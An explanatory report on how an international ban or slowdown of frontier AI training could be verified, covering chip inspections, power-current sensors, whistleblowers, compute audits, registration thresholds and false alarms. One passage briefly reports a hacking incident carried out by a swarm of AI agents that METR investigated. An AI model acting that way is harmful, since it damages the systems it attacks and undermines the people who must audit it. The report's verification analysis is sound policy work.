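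Inspecting a random sample of jobs makes small violations risky. If 1% of the jobs at a data center are forbidden, a sample of 230 has a 90% chance of including one. If only 0.1% are forbidden, inspectors need to sample 2,300 for the same chance. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1% might correspond to 100 chips, far below the significant quantity. These sample sizes assume that inspectors recognize any forbidden job in the sample, but they could recheck old records later with better software.

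Analog sensors measure physical signals such as electric current, which inspectors can compare with the work an owner declares. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used 23.4 hours of current recordings from a chip as it idled, trained models and answered queries. A program trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. These results come from a laboratory, however, and a government would have more time and money than a researcher to develop disguises.

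Whistleblowers are most useful against projects with many staff. If each insider had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, and they decided independently, a project with 200 insiders would have a 63% chance of being reported that year, compared with 10% for a project with 20. Scher suggests rewards modeled on an American program for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

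Interviews could reveal a project of any size if the people involved contradicted one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Better lie detection would help, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, so a suspicious reading could justify only further investigation.

National intelligence agencies can look for projects that have no link to any declared site, without the other government's permission. Nobody can say publicly how small a project they would find. Baker and colleagues warn that other countries would have trouble checking what the agencies reported, which matters if a ban's members have to agree that someone has cheated. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because violators can evade satellites more easily than the layers.

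### When layers share a weakness

Only three of the six layers could detect a secret project on hidden chips: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Nobody can attach a network tap or a current sensor to a chip they don't know about, and the project's owner would not switch on the chips' reporting features.

Suppose that over the life of the project, whistleblowers have a 40% chance of exposing it, interviews 30% and intelligence agencies 50%. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%, so the project has a 79% chance of exposure. That would deter any government whose gain from undetected cheating was less than about 3.8 times its loss if caught.

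But all three layers rely partly on people talking. A government might have a 50% chance of isolating its staff from the outside world. If it succeeds, the three chances fall to 5%, 5% and 20%. If it fails, they rise to 75%, 55% and 80%. Each layer's average chance is the same as before, but the overall chance of exposure drops from 79% to 63%. That lower chance deters a government only if its gain is less than 1.7 times its loss. Adding more layers that also fail when the staff are isolated could never raise the overall chance above 64%. Inspectors would do better to add a layer that doesn't rely on people talking, such as matching chip makers' sales records against the register.

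Technical layers can share weaknesses too. Kimpson's program had to learn from a recording of permitted work. When the recording left out the chip's idle periods, the program raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, an error anyone would have noticed. When the recording included some forbidden training, the program could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. If inspectors used one contaminated recording to set up the sensors at 50 data centers, the sensors could all fail in the same way, and clean results from all 50 sites would be no more reassuring than one.

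### What a 6% error would allow

Inspectors can also audit a company's own records of how it uses its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals about every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen think a basic version would not withstand deliberate cheating, but argue that more robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

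This verification method is designed for a slowdown that limits how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for such research. Under a 15% cap, an error of six percentage points could let it use 21%, which breaks the rule but is about a third of what it used before. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A six-point error would shorten that delay without making the agreement pointless.

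A 6% error would be much more dangerous under a ban. The five largest owners of AI chips had an average of about 2.9 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025. If one of them could use 6% of that average for forbidden training, it would have about 170,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than six times the 26,000 in the example and enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in five and a half months. Any owner that declared more than about 430,000 H100-equivalents could hide more than 26,000 within a 6% error, and xAI, CoreWeave and all five of the largest owners would have declared more than that. To prevent this for the largest five, the error would have to be below 1%.

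A cheater would have trouble using the whole 6%, though. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not improve AI capabilities, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. If 6% of the computing power in that category were going to forbidden work, a sample of 30 would have an 84% chance of including some of it, and two disclosures would have a 98% chance. The auditor would still have to recognize the forbidden work despite the company's description, which could be difficult because the boundary between permitted and forbidden research is vague. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that technical ambiguities in counting computing power already create loopholes in regulation.

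A ban can't avoid this problem by regulating something other than computing power. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any restriction on AI research needs verified accounts of how computing power is allocated, because a violator can ignore the restriction on any chips that nobody is monitoring. The main exception is a requirement to switch the chips off.

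### The revised 16-chip limit

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any group of chips faster than 16 H100s. In April 2026, MIRI tightened this rule after a literature review and a computer simulation suggested that it left too much room for training one model across many small unregistered clusters. The original rule already forbade such training, but inspectors would have struggled to enforce it because any cluster they found would have looked legal.

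The new rule would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips were slow enough to pass the original test. Memory limits the size of the model a cluster can handle. Nvidia's H200, for example, is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so the largest unregistered cluster of H200s would shrink from 16 chips to nine.

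MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the change nearly doubles a violator's cost of training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many clusters. The extra clusters probably matter more than the money, at least if the violator is a government. If each cluster independently had a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered in a year, the chance of at least one discovery would be 18% with 2,000 clusters and 63% with 10,000. MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep it secret.

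That conclusion depends on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger training runs that nobody has attempted. If better methods let a violator train the same model on fewer clusters, MIRI would have to lower the limit again. A lower limit would cover more universities and small companies, all of which inspectors would have to monitor.

### Verifying limits on research

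In the earlier table, slowing algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 20% a year raises the significant quantity from 26,000 chips to 200,000. If limits on research succeeded, the ban could therefore tolerate an undetected project almost eight times as large. Partial success would also help, because most research violations cause incremental harm.

It is unclear how many people inspectors would have to watch. Scher guesses that the top 500 researchers matter most. Interviewing each of them monthly would take 6,000 interviews a year, which would be manageable. But he estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have relevant skills. Interviewing 30,000 people monthly would take 360,000 interviews a year, so inspectors would have to choose whom to see.

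Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. Some, such as search warrants approved by an international judge and sting operations that offer researchers illegal work, are meant to uncover secret projects. Others apply to companies with the skills to break the rules. Inspectors could work inside these companies full time, as regulators have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI software could read a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden methods, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also test the company's models for improvements that its declared work did not explain.

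These methods vary in quality, and Scher acknowledges that some may be undesirable. Monitoring the work computers of thousands of researchers would be seriously intrusive, and an inspector might have trouble telling whether a new idea would make AI more capable or only safer. Small experiments, which produced many of the innovations that Barnett studied, would often escape detection even with these methods. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

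AI systems that can do research weaken this approach, because much of it depends on skilled people being scarce and able to talk. Each system that replaces a human removes a potential whistleblower. On the earlier assumptions, a project that cut its staff from 200 to 20 would lower its annual chance of being exposed by a whistleblower from 63% to 10%.

AI systems that do research may be easier to monitor than human researchers if they run on declared chips. Inspectors could allow the chips to run only approved models and screen the models' work for forbidden research, which would raise fewer legal and ethical objections than reading people's messages. Hidden chips would then be the main place to use AI for illegal research, so a ban would depend even more on finding them.

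### False alarms

Kimpson's sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. This estimate rests on a single alarm, so the real rate could be several times higher or lower. Even so, no inspectorate could investigate anything close to that many alarms.

A forbidden training run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors wouldn't need an answer within three seconds. They could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips triggered them together for hours. This would remove most random errors, but not errors that affect every chip at once, which might happen if an operator introduced a model whose power use was new to the program.

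AI could do some of the investigating, but it can be expensive and make errors. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hacking incident in which a swarm of AI agents left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI systems to read them, and its staff still doubted whether the systems' account was accurate. If the same AI model reviewed every site's records, a type of violation it had trouble recognizing could go unnoticed at all of them.

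Even a few unresolved alarms could damage a ban politically. Suppose inspectors refer 20 suspicious cases a year to the ban's members and explain 18 of them. The other two may be false alarms, but after ten years any government that wanted to leave could cite 20 unexplained cases.

### Cost and readiness

The *System overview* draft aims for equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At 2025 prices, 20 million H100s would cost about $630 billion, so the equipment would cost up to $63 billion at 10% and about $6 billion at 1%. A government that feared superintelligence would probably accept either cost. Companies might resist even the lower one if they expected the equipment to slow their chips or expose their secrets.

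Time is a bigger obstacle than money. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things states could verify now or soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* agrees that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately, but says the vast majority of the methods it reviews still need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The human layers could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

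Some cruder measures might be ready earlier. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between server racks with links that run at internet speeds, about 4,000 times slower. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little communication between racks, but they would be much worse at training large models together. Inspectors could check the cables by looking at them. Another idea, regularly wiping the servers' memory to destroy half-trained models, is less promising because it would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory, which may not be achievable.

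Cryptography could eventually provide stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular response, and suggests they could help verify limits on the pace of AI. Such proofs could show that a company's declared answers came from an approved model, but not what its other chips were doing, so inspectors would still need a complete count of chips.

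If governments agreed to a ban now, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. David (in Somerville) (2026) makes this point in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, and adds that better verification tools would let the data centers reopen. A shutdown would be easier to verify, but it would take away services that many people use, which would make the ban harder to agree on and keep.

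A less costly option is to let the chips run approved models but not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this approach alone. Verifying limits on training is probably harder than verifying that no training happens, but limits would let some training continue. The choice matters more for a ban with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, under which thousands of legal training runs might be under way at any time, than for a strict ban, which would allow little training anyway.

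The United States and China would have to trust whatever verification methods they chose. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on November 24 (Shih, Song et al., 2026), discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each country could check. The researchers sort the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They see the three as complementary, but note that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, involving government and industry. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to start preparing verification measures.

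The joint testing that Daley recommends has a precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Panda and McKeon, who think politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has, propose an exchange among verification experts for AI. The two governments could go further with a joint exercise in which one team hid a few thousand chips and another tried to find them. That would give negotiators their first measurement of how likely inspectors are to notice a hidden site in a given month.
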